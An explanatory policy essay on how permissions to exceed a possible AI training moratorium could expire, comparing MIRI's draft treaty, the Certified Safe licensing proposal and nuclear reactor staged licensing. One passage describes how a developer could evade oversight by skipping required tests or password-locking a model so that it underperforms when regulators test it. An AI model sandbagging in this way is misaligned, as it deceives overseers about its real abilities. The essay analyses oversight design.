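# Measuring the duration of an AI training exemption by date, compute budget or evaluation checkpoint

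## What a training exemption is and what can end it

A training exemption is permission for a named developer to carry out a training run that a training moratorium would otherwise forbid. A moratorium is an agreed or legislated halt on training AI models above a stated size or capability. No such halt is in force in December 2026, but a new campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. At least one full draft of a halt allows exceptions.

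Each exemption needs an end, because otherwise the developer could keep training indefinitely and the halt would have no effect on it. The end could be a date, an amount of computation, or a test that the model has to pass before training continues. The choice matters because time, computation and ability do not increase in proportion to one another while a model trains.

### How developers make a frontier model

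A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. It starts as a neural network whose weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output) are more or less random. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next piece of an enormous collection of text and other data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes large data centres full of specialised chips and, for the biggest models, weeks or months. In post-training, the developer trains the model on narrower material, rewards the answers that human raters prefer, and teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, post-training needs far less computing power than pretraining. But the article's growth figures stop at May 2024, and developers have since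 put much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) into post-training, so the comparison is dated.

Throughout the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights partway through training. Developers routinely do this because chips fail, and a crash without a recent copy would waste weeks of work. Checkpoints also mean that a developer who has to stop when a permission ends does not lose the run, because it can load the last copy a month or a year later and continue training. Outside testers can use the same copies to examine the model as it was at earlier stages. Stopping prevents further gains, but the developer keeps the partly trained model and everything gained up to that point.

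The usual measure of a run's size is the number of FLOP it used, one FLOP being one arithmetic operation on a computer. The law-journal article compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; the speed of the chips, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the speed of the car. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. GPT-4, from OpenAI, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2025 roughly 30 models had done so, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty for a halt. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI built with present methods as a likely catastrophe.)

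Training a model with more FLOP, and correspondingly more data and weights, improves its predictions smoothly enough that researchers can plot the curve in advance. Its capabilities are harder to foresee. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, then jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly right answer as wrong, and think the underlying progress is gradual. They may be right, but a nearly correct sum or cyberattack is often useless, so the regulator cares about the point at which the model gets it right, and a count of operations can't predict that point.

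### Who would want an exemption

A moratorium on all training above some number of FLOP would also cover specialised models. A drug company, for example, could not exceed the limit to train a model on protein structures and patient records, even if it had no interest in building a general assistant. MIRI's draft would let an international body authorise specialised runs of about this kind for narrow safety or medical purposes.

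A company would get a training exemption based on a description of its data, its purpose and roughly how capable the model will be. Nobody can be sure in advance that the description will still fit after another three months of training, or that the company won't slip in some general text because it improves the results. The exemption therefore has to end at some point, which the drafter can set by date, compute budget or evaluation checkpoint.

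### Three measures and what each holds fixed

A calendar limit ends the permission on a date or after a number of days. It fixes time and nothing else. The amount of training that fits into the time is simply the speed of the chips multiplied by how long they run:

total FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds of training

Two developers with identical thirty-day exemptions can do very different amounts of training if one can afford more chips. A cluster that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and 2.6 × 10²⁶ in thirty days. Doubling the number of chips doubles both figures.

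A compute budget ends the permission once the developer has used a stated number of FLOP, however long that takes. With a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips in the example would finish in under twelve days, and half as many chips would take a little over twenty-three. The budget does not fix the quality of the result, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. The law-journal article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. Some proposals therefore count effective compute, which is FLOP adjusted for such gains.

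An evaluation checkpoint is a point in training at which the model is tested and the developer needs fresh approval to continue. The model has to meet a standard or stay below a danger level, and the developer may use as many days and as many FLOP as it needs. Of the three measures, this one is closest to what people worry about. However, somebody has to decide when to hold the test. In practice that means every so many days or every so many FLOP, so an evaluation checkpoint usually relies on one of the other two measures. The tests may also fail to detect that a model has passed a dangerous level of ability.

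### Four things an expiry rule has to settle

An exemption's duration can still be ambiguous after its measure is named. A developer's lawyer could interpret "ninety days" or "10²⁶ FLOP" in several ways, though both sound precise.

The drafter has to say when the count starts. Ninety days could run from the signing of the permit or from the first day of training, and the difference would matter a great deal to a developer waiting for chips. For a compute budget, if the drug company starts with a model that someone else pretrained, the drafter has to say whether the FLOP used to train that model count toward the budget. California legislators addressed a similar question in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have produced a distinct covered model, and anything less only a derivative of the old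 one. A similar rule in a moratorium would set how much extra training a developer could do before it needed a new permission.

The rule also has to define what it counts. Days are fairly easy to count, although a rule could include only the days on which the chips were running. FLOP are harder because, according to the law-journal article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs and all post-training, while the European Union's AI Act includes a good deal more. Two developers could therefore each truthfully report 10²⁶ FLOP and have done quite different amounts of computation. For an evaluation checkpoint, the rule has to specify which abilities the test covers and what score counts as passing.

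The three measures also differ in how hard they are to check. Anyone can see that a date has passed, but under any of the three, confirming that the chips have stopped requires access to the building or its records. FLOP totals come from the developer's own logs unless an auditor or a device attached to the chips supplies a second figure. They are attractive because a developer can estimate them before training and others can verify them afterwards. Testing is the most demanding, because the tester needs the model, people who know how to draw out its abilities, and usually help from the developer, which has an interest in the outcome.

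The last matter is what happens by default if the limit arrives before the regulator has decided on a renewal. Either training stops, or it continues until the decision. This rule is easy to leave out of a draft, though it can matter more than the size of the limit. If training stops, a regulator's delay costs the developer money and has the same effect as a refusal. If training continues, delay favours the developer, who has little reason to hurry its paperwork, and the limit only marks when a review is due. Stopping is less drastic than it sounds, because the developer can resume the run from a saved checkpoint and use the idle chips for permitted work in the meantime, but this does not reduce the cost of a missed launch.

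### What an expiry is for

The right measure depends on the drafter's purpose. One purpose is to limit how much capability a developer can gain under a single approval. A compute budget does this indirectly, by limiting the input, and it can fail because even a modest budget may span one of the jumps in ability described above. An evaluation checkpoint does it directly, as long as the tests are good and the interval between them is short. A calendar limit does it badly because, as already noted, a developer can fit more training into the same period by doubling the chips.

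Another purpose of a limit is to make officials review a permission as knowledge changes, since they approve a run based on what they know at the time. The compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If that growth continued, the largest runs would grow sixteen- to twenty-fivefold during a two-year permission. An expiry date suits this purpose because it arrives whether or not the developer has made progress. Under a compute budget, a developer that trains slowly or pauses could still be using a permission long after the reasons for granting it had gone out of date.

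The holder also wants predictability, because a company about to spend very large sums on chips and electricity needs to know how much training it has been promised. It can know this in advance from a date or a FLOP figure. An evaluation checkpoint leaves it waiting for the result, and the better the test is at catching unexpected abilities, the less the company can know beforehand. No measure does well on all of these criteria, which is the main reason to consider combining them.

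### The legal position in December 2026

There is nothing to be exempt from at present. No government has a training moratorium in force, and US federal law has no licence for training. The European Union's AI Act does include a compute threshold, but crossing it brings duties such as reporting and evaluation, with no requirement to ask first. In the United States President Trump revoked the 2023 order in which President Biden had set a similar threshold. His own order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary. Nothing in that part of the order, according to its own text, authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or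 permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. (That withholds a power from officials. It would not stop Congress from creating a licence by statute.)

What followed looked much like licensing, at least for releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that Anthropic had unveiled days earlier, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later officials allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said it would offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Commerce Department dropped its restrictions on the two Anthropic models on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed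 signals* (2026) presents this reversal as part of a volatile policy. The following week an unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for a general launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that this came after further testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, and that OpenAI had kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions.

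The White House rejects that description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the timing of releases was up to the companies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues the opposite in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but thinks the steps together did, because a company that had watched Anthropic's models disappear would hardly treat the next request as optional. The "green light" claim comes from one unnamed source, and an official has denied it. The Center's argument doesn't depend on that claim, though, because the export controls were public and OpenAI itself said that it had limited its launch at the government's request. It seems fair to say that in June and July the government was in effect approving some releases.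 Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) called such government approval unthinkable only months before.

Later practice is harder to judge because the administration finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two count as one source on licensing.

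The episode is a small test of the four matters above. On paper, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before a release date that the developer chooses, and then the developer can go ahead. In June the arrangement was closer to an evaluation checkpoint with no published standard. Fable 5 was restricted for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 was due to wait 13 days between its limited preview and its public launch on 9 July. Both periods are shorter than 30 days, yet OpenAI could tell its customers in advance only that it expected broader availability "in the coming weeks". It also said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

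All of this concerned finished models, since the Commerce Department stepped in after Anthropic had trained and publicly released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither the June order nor the latest commitments give any official a say in how long a training run may last. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on AI safety in September and agreed in early December to dates for carrying it out. They are to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

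## Two draft regimes for permitting AI training

Permissions for AI training exist only in proposals so far, two of which are detailed enough to examine. MIRI's draft treaty would ban large training runs worldwide, with some exceptions. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing scheme for the United States alone, which has no ban but would require developers to get approval before starting a very large run. Both proposals specify how a run begins and who may interrupt it, but neither sets an end date for the permission.

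### The limits in the treaty draft

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft in November 2025 as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join later. Under Article IV, a developer may train with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone, needs approval first between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and may not train above 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, which also covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those older models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers have published the weights for a good number of them. Nobody can take those weights back, but governments could still limit how much people improve the models.

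These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4 took more than ten times the limit. The drafters wanted a figure below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous, with some room for better algorithms. By the estimate they use, such improvements cut the FLOP needed for a given ability to about a third every year. They would have preferred to limit ability directly, but it is very hard to predict before training, so they used FLOP as a stand-in.

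Time does matter in the draft, because of its rules on hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. A cheat who stayed below the hardware limit would therefore have to hide the training run for about two years to reach the banned size.

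### How a run gets approved

Suppose a drug company plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, inside the permitted band. Its government reports the run to the treaty's technical body, hands over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and gives the body's staff supervised access to the data. If the government withholds data, the body may refuse the run for that reason alone. American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and give written approval before training starts. Inspectors from either country may refuse or demand changes.

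During the run, the technical body may monitor training and ask for saved checkpoints, including the final model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it judges that training can safely continue. The order can apply to one run or to a whole class of runs. The company may change its training procedure only in small ways that the body approved at the outset, and it must report each change to the body when it makes it.

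The draft uses FLOP to decide which rules apply to a run, and monitoring to catch what the FLOP thresholds miss. In the permitted band, the 10²⁴ ceiling works as a compute budget that is the same for everyone. The company's own figure is a weaker limit, because it is only an estimate and Article IV has no rule for a run that passes its declared 5 × 10²³. The monitoring is not an evaluation checkpoint, because nobody has to test the model at any particular point and training continues unless somebody orders it to stop. The body uses its own testing programme, in Article XIII, to update the FLOP thresholds for everyone, not to decide whether a particular run may proceed.

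The power to pause a training run is less useful when the chips are faster. A company with a thousand H100s would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough time for inspectors to request a copy, test it and argue about the results. A cluster that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP per second would finish in under three hours, probably before the inspectors had loaded the first saved checkpoint.

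Another published version of Article IV treats 30 days of silence from the reviewing agency as approval. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice, though a country may appeal against excessive delay. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes approval by on-site inspectors, so the version that requires their approval is the one to use. If the reviewers do nothing, that version blocks the training run, while the 30-day version lets it go ahead. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because the 30-day limit would bind the agency only if it failed to send an extension notice.

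### Carve-outs and the missing end date

If the drug company needs more than 10²⁴ FLOP, it will need a carve-out, the draft's version of a training exemption. The technical body may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that its Director-General considers safe. The United States or China can veto the decision. In the version with the 30-day rule, a carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the treaty's Executive Council instead. A carve-out can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight. It can also give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval.

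The treaty covers all this in one short paragraph, which sets no end date, fixed evaluation checkpoint or duration for a carve-out. The drafters specify time periods nearly everywhere else. Countries must update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A conference reviews the agreement every three years, and a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. The Director-General may change a FLOP threshold alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft has no similar automatic expiry for a developer's permission to exceed the ban. This may be unfinished work, since the drafters also leave the details of monitoring to an annex that doesn't exist yet.

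If the drug company gets a carve-out for a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it isn't clear whether the permission covers only that run or the whole activity. The wording allows carve-outs for "activities" and refers to training runs in the plural, so the company's lawyers could argue that medical modelling in general is now permitted. The company could then train a larger model every year, on data that drifts from protein structures towards general text, without applying for another carve-out. The inspectors might object to a particular run, but the treaty body would already have declared the activity safe.

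The paragraph also sets no limit on the size of an exempted run. Without a carve-out, the ban stops a run planned below 10²⁴ FLOP from growing past that threshold. A carve-out removes that ceiling, so the company's estimate is the only number on file for the run's size.

The company may also wait two years for chips before it starts training. The draft partly addresses this, perhaps by accident, because the approval covers particular code and the company can't quietly swap in better algorithms developed during the wait. But officials may learn in that time that models of this kind are riskier than they thought, and the draft sets no date by which they must review the approval.

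The draft also does not settle when a run is finished. If the company trained a little longer from its last saved checkpoint, that would count as post-training, which has a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. But the definitions apply the ceiling to each run and have no rule for adding successive runs together. Under a literal reading, a developer could do 9 × 10²² FLOP of further training again and again.

A pause has the same gap, though here it hurts the developer. The order lasts until the technical body considers it safe to resume, and the body has no deadline for deciding. The drafters think the halt may have to last for decades, so a pause could in principle last as long. The only scheduled review is the conference held every three years. It covers the treaty as a whole, so someone would have to raise an old carve-out or pause for the conference to consider it.

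### The licence in *Certified Safe*

Salvador wrote *Certified Safe* as a Harvard undergraduate. He modelled his scheme mostly on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft in the United States, and partly on the country's drug regulator. A Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy would run an approval process for models that developers plan to train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for MIRI's ban. A model like DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal to train under MIRI's treaty but too small to need a licence under Salvador's scheme.

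A developer above the threshold applies for a Training Authorization. The five-part application describes the model, its training data and where the developer means to release it. It gives a timeline with the FLOP for pretraining and each later stage, and predicts the model's abilities at saved checkpoints. The last two parts cover safety measures during training and data centre security, since a half-trained model can also be stolen. A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials then checks the claims and decides whether to grant the authorization.

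The predictions are the most original part of the scheme. For each of several saved checkpoints, the developer must state the scores it expects on standard tests, with a tolerance range around each, and defend them with evidence such as results from its earlier models. The developer has reason to predict honestly, because overestimating the model's abilities means paying for unnecessary security, while underestimating them risks a pause partway through training. The weakness, which Salvador admits in a footnote, is that the method will not necessarily predict abilities that appear suddenly, and those are the ones a regulator would most like to know about in advance.

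During training, the developer tests the model at saved checkpoints, running lightweight tests very often and the full set at regular intervals. If a score falls outside its predicted range, the developer revises its later predictions. If the new predictions are much higher than the old ones, it has to strengthen its safety and security measures. In extreme cases, the board may force a pause. Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the best in existence after only a third of its training and should still improve a great deal.

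The board may also pause a run if the developer's updated predictions would probably have led it to refuse authorisation in the first place, so each test is in effect a new review of the application. Even so, the tests fall short of an evaluation checkpoint, because training continues unless the board acts. Salvador chose this design because a frontier run lasts only several months. Drug regulators may take up to 30 days to review the plan for each phase of a trial, and similar waits would considerably lengthen a training run. Under his proposal, the agency writes its requirements for release while the model is still training.

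The developer runs these tests itself, so it could cheat. Salvador gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million diesel cars with devices that lowered emissions only in the laboratory. An AI developer could skip the expensive tests except at a few major points. It could also train a model to perform badly unless the user enters a password, so that the regulator sees a weaker model than the company has. Inspections might catch this. Salvador says that the neglect of required safety measures is a problem of unknown size, and that the secret use of an unapproved model inside the company is a problem that needs much more work. The second problem matters for any expiry rule, because a developer that has stopped training can still copy the model and let its own engineers use it.

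Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar regime that draws on nuclear governance (the IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency and the NPT the Non-Proliferation Treaty). Developers would at first only notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they would need approval in advance. Independent evaluators would test the model throughout training. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so the run would not happen unless regulators were assured that the risk was low enough.

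### How long an authorisation lasts

A Training Authorization in *Certified Safe* has no expiry date. It contains an approved timeline, but a developer that misses a deadline faces only a possible delay to its final certification, a rule that Salvador took from an FAA guide. This gives a company racing to release a product a reason to keep to the timeline, but a developer in no hurry loses nothing by training slowly.

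The authorisation also contains a breakdown of the total compute, and the agency is supposed to check that the run matches it, so using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on an approval for 2 × 10²⁶ would be a breach. The draft does not specify whether the permission lapses at the approved total or the developer can ask for more. In practice, the authorisation ends when the developer submits a final model and moves on to release testing.

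The certificate for a released model has no fixed term either. Salvador writes that certifications "need not require regular renewal" because the frontier of AI moves quickly. He presumably means that a newer model would replace the old one before renewal was due, since elsewhere he puts the gap between generations at one to two years. Inspections, reports of harmful incidents and periodic tests would continue, and the agency could suspend or revoke a certificate.

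That reasoning suits an industry in which everyone is training new models. Under a moratorium, few new models would appear, and an exempted model could remain among the most capable for years. Anyone who adapted *Certified Safe* to a moratorium would have to add the renewal date that Salvador thought unnecessary.

### Inspectors with a share of the compute

An earlier proposal, *Compute Thresholds*, sets two compute limits to reduce the risk of an accident during training itself, which it compares to a laboratory leak. State or international inspectors must oversee any run above the Frontier threshold while it happens. Training above the Horizon threshold is forbidden by default, and an exception needs both a supermajority of an expert board and the unanimous consent of the countries involved.

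The inspectors test for dangerous abilities at various points during training and may pause the run whenever the model seems to be becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer can appeal. The inspectors also receive a fixed fraction of the run's compute budget for their own work. The proposal leaves the fraction open, but at 2 per cent, for example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would give them 2 × 10²³ FLOP for testing. This solves a problem that the other schemes don't address, which is that inspectors need chips to draw out a model's abilities and would otherwise get them only when it suited the developer.

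*Compute Thresholds* also closes the gap in the treaty draft's definitions. It counts all the computation in a model's history since September 2021, including the training of any earlier model it builds on and of any models that generated its training data. A developer therefore couldn't stay under the limit by splitting one large run into ten small ones.

Both limits rise a little every day on a published schedule, so that the end of a pause doesn't bring a sudden jump in AI ability. The expert board can lower them quickly if someone discovers a more efficient way to train. An exception above the Horizon threshold would gradually become unnecessary, because the limit would eventually rise past it. The developer would then be under the ordinary rules without anyone having ended the exception.

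### Whether to allow exceptions at all

Salvador reports the concern that approval rules concentrate development in large companies, which can afford the process and lobby the regulator. He thinks the problem is minor, because only a few rich firms train such models anyway and the government could subsidise newcomers. His argument is less convincing under a halt, when a company with an exemption can pull ahead while its competitors are legally barred from training. The vetoes in the treaty draft create a similar problem between countries, since the United States could block a Chinese hospital project, or China an American one, for reasons unrelated to safety.

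A more basic objection is that a limit is either safe for everyone to cross or safe for no one. One critic raised it against an earlier plan for a global cap on training compute, which would have let a single multinational consortium train above the cap. The world would adopt such a cap because nobody knows how to build very capable AI safely, and the consortium wouldn't know either. If the cap is so low that crossing it is plainly harmless, every country will want to cross it for its own projects. If it is high enough that crossing might be disastrous, the consortium could cause the disaster as easily as anyone else, however good its security. The critic also thinks that people can accept a rule without exceptions when the alternative is that everyone dies, but are much less likely to accept one that exempts a group considered more responsible than they are.

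The argument assumes that FLOP is what makes a run dangerous, but the treaty uses FLOP only as a proxy for ability. A protein model and a general assistant may both take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but only the assistant is likely to become good at hacking. Exempting the protein model corrects an error in the crude limit, so the objection doesn't rule out exemptions that stay narrow. This reply doesn't help the consortium, because it would be training the kind of general model that the cap is meant to prevent.

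Belfield offers a defence that would cover something like the consortium, although he isn't writing about a halt. He argues that a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than rival projects by technology giants or single governments. He seems right about theft, misuse and haste, which depend on who is training. A project under tight security is harder to steal from, and one with no competitor close behind can more easily stop when a test goes badly. His argument is a weaker answer to the critic's main fear, that the AI escapes human control, because good security and broad membership don't provide a way to prevent that. Belfield would at least begin with a pilot project and increase the investment according to how it went.

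People usually won't know whether a given run is dangerous, though the dilemma assumes they will. The treaty's limit is deliberately below the level its drafters consider dangerous, so a general model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is probably harmless. One trained with 10²⁷ may not be, and nobody can say where between them the danger starts. A developer that trains in short stretches, with outside testing after each, could go some way past the limit without much risk, provided that the tests are good and the permission stops when they find something new. Under an open-ended exemption, a single decision could cover everything from 2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

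## Staged licensing of nuclear power plants

Nuclear regulators have granted permission in stages for decades. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor. It must pass one set of tests before it loads fuel and others while it raises the power. The licence ends on a fixed date, normally after 40 years, and some of its limits depend on how much the reactor has been used. Reactor licensing therefore combines evaluation checkpoints, a calendar limit and something close to a compute budget.

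### Permission to load fuel

The older route to a licence, under Part 50 of the federal energy regulations, has two steps. The company gets a construction permit on the strength of a preliminary design, builds the plant, and then asks for an operating licence. Before granting one, the NRC has to make the findings listed in eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*, including one that the company has finished building what it said it would. (The eCFR is the government's online text of its regulations.)

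By that point the company has spent nearly all the money. The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a well-known case. In 1985 the NRC let its owner run the reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power without an approved evacuation plan for the surrounding area. Full power required a plan, and the county and state governments refused to take part because they thought nobody could evacuate Long Island in time. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant. Shoreham had cost more than $5 billion and never went above 5 per cent. Even that brief operation had made the reactor radioactive and much more expensive to demolish.

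In 1989 the NRC added another route, Part 52, which moves most of the argument to before construction. The company applies for a combined licence to build and operate the plant. In that licence the NRC lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform and the results that count as passing. These acceptance criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant conforms to its licence, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. When the plant is ready years later, the main remaining question is whether it meets the criteria.

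eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* contains the timetable for answering it. The company tells the NRC at least 270 days before it plans to load fuel, and updates its schedule every 30 days. The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before the planned date, and anyone affected has 60 days to ask for a hearing. The request has to show at the outset that the plant fails one of the criteria and that the failure would endanger the public, so an opponent can't use it to reopen the whole licence. If the NRC grants a hearing, it may let the plant run in the meantime, but only after deciding that interim operation is safe enough. This is a compromise between the two default rules that a drafter could choose for a late decision, because neither the company nor the objector wins merely by waiting.

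The company may not operate the plant until the NRC finds that it meets the criteria. This is a full evaluation checkpoint, because the standard is fixed in advance and the plant cannot start operating if nobody acts. After the finding, the criteria expire, except any still before a hearing, and other rules govern the plant. This works because a pump that passes its test is still the same pump the next day, whereas an AI model that resumes training after a test is a different model within days.

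### Vogtle Unit 3 from licence to full power

When the NRC (2022) authorised Southern Nuclear to load fuel at Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, it announced that the reactor was the first to reach start-up under a combined licence. The table gives the main dates and who approved each step.

| Date | Step | Decision by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2012 | Combined licence | NRC |
| 29 July 2022 | Last report on the acceptance criteria | Southern Nuclear |
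| 3 August 2022 | Finding that the plant meets all the criteria | NRC |
| October 2022 | Fuel loading | Southern Nuclear |
| 6 March 2023 | First self-sustaining chain reaction | Southern Nuclear |
| 1 April 2023 | Connection to the grid | Southern Nuclear |
| 29 May 2023 | Full power | Southern Nuclear |
| 31 July 2023 | Commercial operation | Southern Nuclear |

The NRC's staff based the August finding mainly on the company's notifications and on inspections of its work, according to the agency's notice. Inspectors did not repeat every test. The arrangement resembles the one in *Certified Safe*, and it depends on the company losing more from a false report than from a late one.

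Start-up testing was meant to show that the cooling and steam systems worked together at full temperature and pressure with fuel inside, according to a company statement reprinted by AllOnGeorgia, a local news site. Operators then start the chain reaction and hold the power at no more than 5 per cent. Vogtle 3 produces 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power, so 5 per cent is 170 megawatts. Among other things, the operators measure how strongly the control rods slow the reaction and how the reaction changes as the water warms. They compare each measurement with a value that engineers calculated beforehand, and a result outside the tolerance means that somebody has misunderstood the core. Salvador's scheme would have developers compare benchmark scores with predictions in the same way.

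After that, the operators raise the power in steps, typically to about 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, and pause at each level to run more tests. In some tests they deliberately shut the reactor down to see how the plant reacts. At Vogtle 3, operators found a cooling pipe that vibrated too much, which delayed the first chain reaction, and later a faulty generator seal, which delayed commercial operation. Neither problem had prevented the plant from meeting its acceptance criteria the summer before.

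As the last five rows of the table show, the NRC's approval covered everything from fuel loading to full power, as long as Southern Nuclear followed the test programme in its licence. To go from one phase to the next, the company had to notify the agency that it had finished the tests, but it did not have to wait for a reply. The plateaus were stages in the test programme, but they were not hold points, which an operator may not pass until the regulator consents.

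The NRC has used something closer to hold points when it was less sure of the physics. In 2006 the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant raised its maximum output by a fifth. Similar increases had cracked a large steel component, the steam dryer, at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois. The NRC therefore made Vermont Yankee stop after every increase of 5 per cent, submit its vibration data, and wait 96 hours after the agency confirmed receipt. The plant could continue if NRC staff did not object within that time, so a slow review could not delay it indefinitely. On the first step a reading exceeded its limit, and the plant held its output steady while engineers worked out why.

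Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), can divide a plant's construction and commissioning into stages and forbid the company to start the next stage without the ONR's consent. In 2018, the company building the Hinkley Point C plant in Somerset needed this consent before it could pour the first concrete for the reactor building.

### When the forty years start

A reactor licence in the United States can last at most 40 years. Congress set that limit in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, when no commercial plant had yet run in the country and nobody knew how long one would last. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC attributes the figure to "antitrust and financial reasons", with no basis in safety. Forty years gave an electricity company enough time to pay off its loans, and the expiry date prevented any company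 from holding a site's privileges for ever.

The law left the starting point less clear. The government at first counted the 40 years from the construction permit, so a company that took six years to build its plant had only 34 years to run it. The NRC changed this in the 1980s and let existing owners amend their licences to recover the lost time. Under Part 50, the clock now starts when the NRC issues the operating licence, and the term is shorter if the plant's useful life is shorter, according to the NRC's *Continuation of license*. Under a combined licence, it starts when the NRC finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria or allows interim operation, according to the NRC's *Duration of combined license*. Vogtle 3 can therefore run until August 2062. If the clock had started when the licence was issued, the plant would have to close in February 2052, and ten and a half of its 40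 years would have passed before fuel was loaded.

A training exemption would have the same problem while its holder waited for chips, but if the count started on the first day of training, the developer could put off the run for years. Nuclear law deals with this by setting a separate time limit for construction. A construction permit states the earliest and latest dates for finishing the plant, and it expires if the company misses the latest date without showing good cause for an extension.

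The clause under which a construction permit lapses if the plant is not finished by a set date has not been much of a threat. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, got its construction permit for Watts Bar Unit 2 in 1973, stopped work in 1985, started again in 2007 and received its operating licence in 2015. The NRC extended the completion date each time it was needed. The deadline had some value because it made the company explain the delays, but an agency that has watched a company spend billions on a half-built plant is unlikely to let the permit lapse. Officials would face similar pressure to extend a training exemption for a half-trained model.

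### Renewal that keeps the old licence alive

Each renewal adds up to 20 years, and the company can renew again, according to the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Issuance of a renewed license*. A plant can therefore reach 80 years with two renewals. According to the NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Regulations*, the agency began to study ageing plants in 1982, and a technical group concluded that many kinds of ageing were "readily manageable" and no bar to longer operation. The agency adopted its renewal rule in 1991. Congress chose the original limit partly to suit lenders, but engineers now have to show that cables, concrete and steel will last before a plant can operate beyond it.

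When reviewing a renewal, the NRC looks only at environmental effects and how the company will manage ageing, and takes the rest of the existing licence as adequate. The agency can order safety changes at any time, without waiting for the licence to expire, but at renewal it does not ask whether it would approve the same design today.

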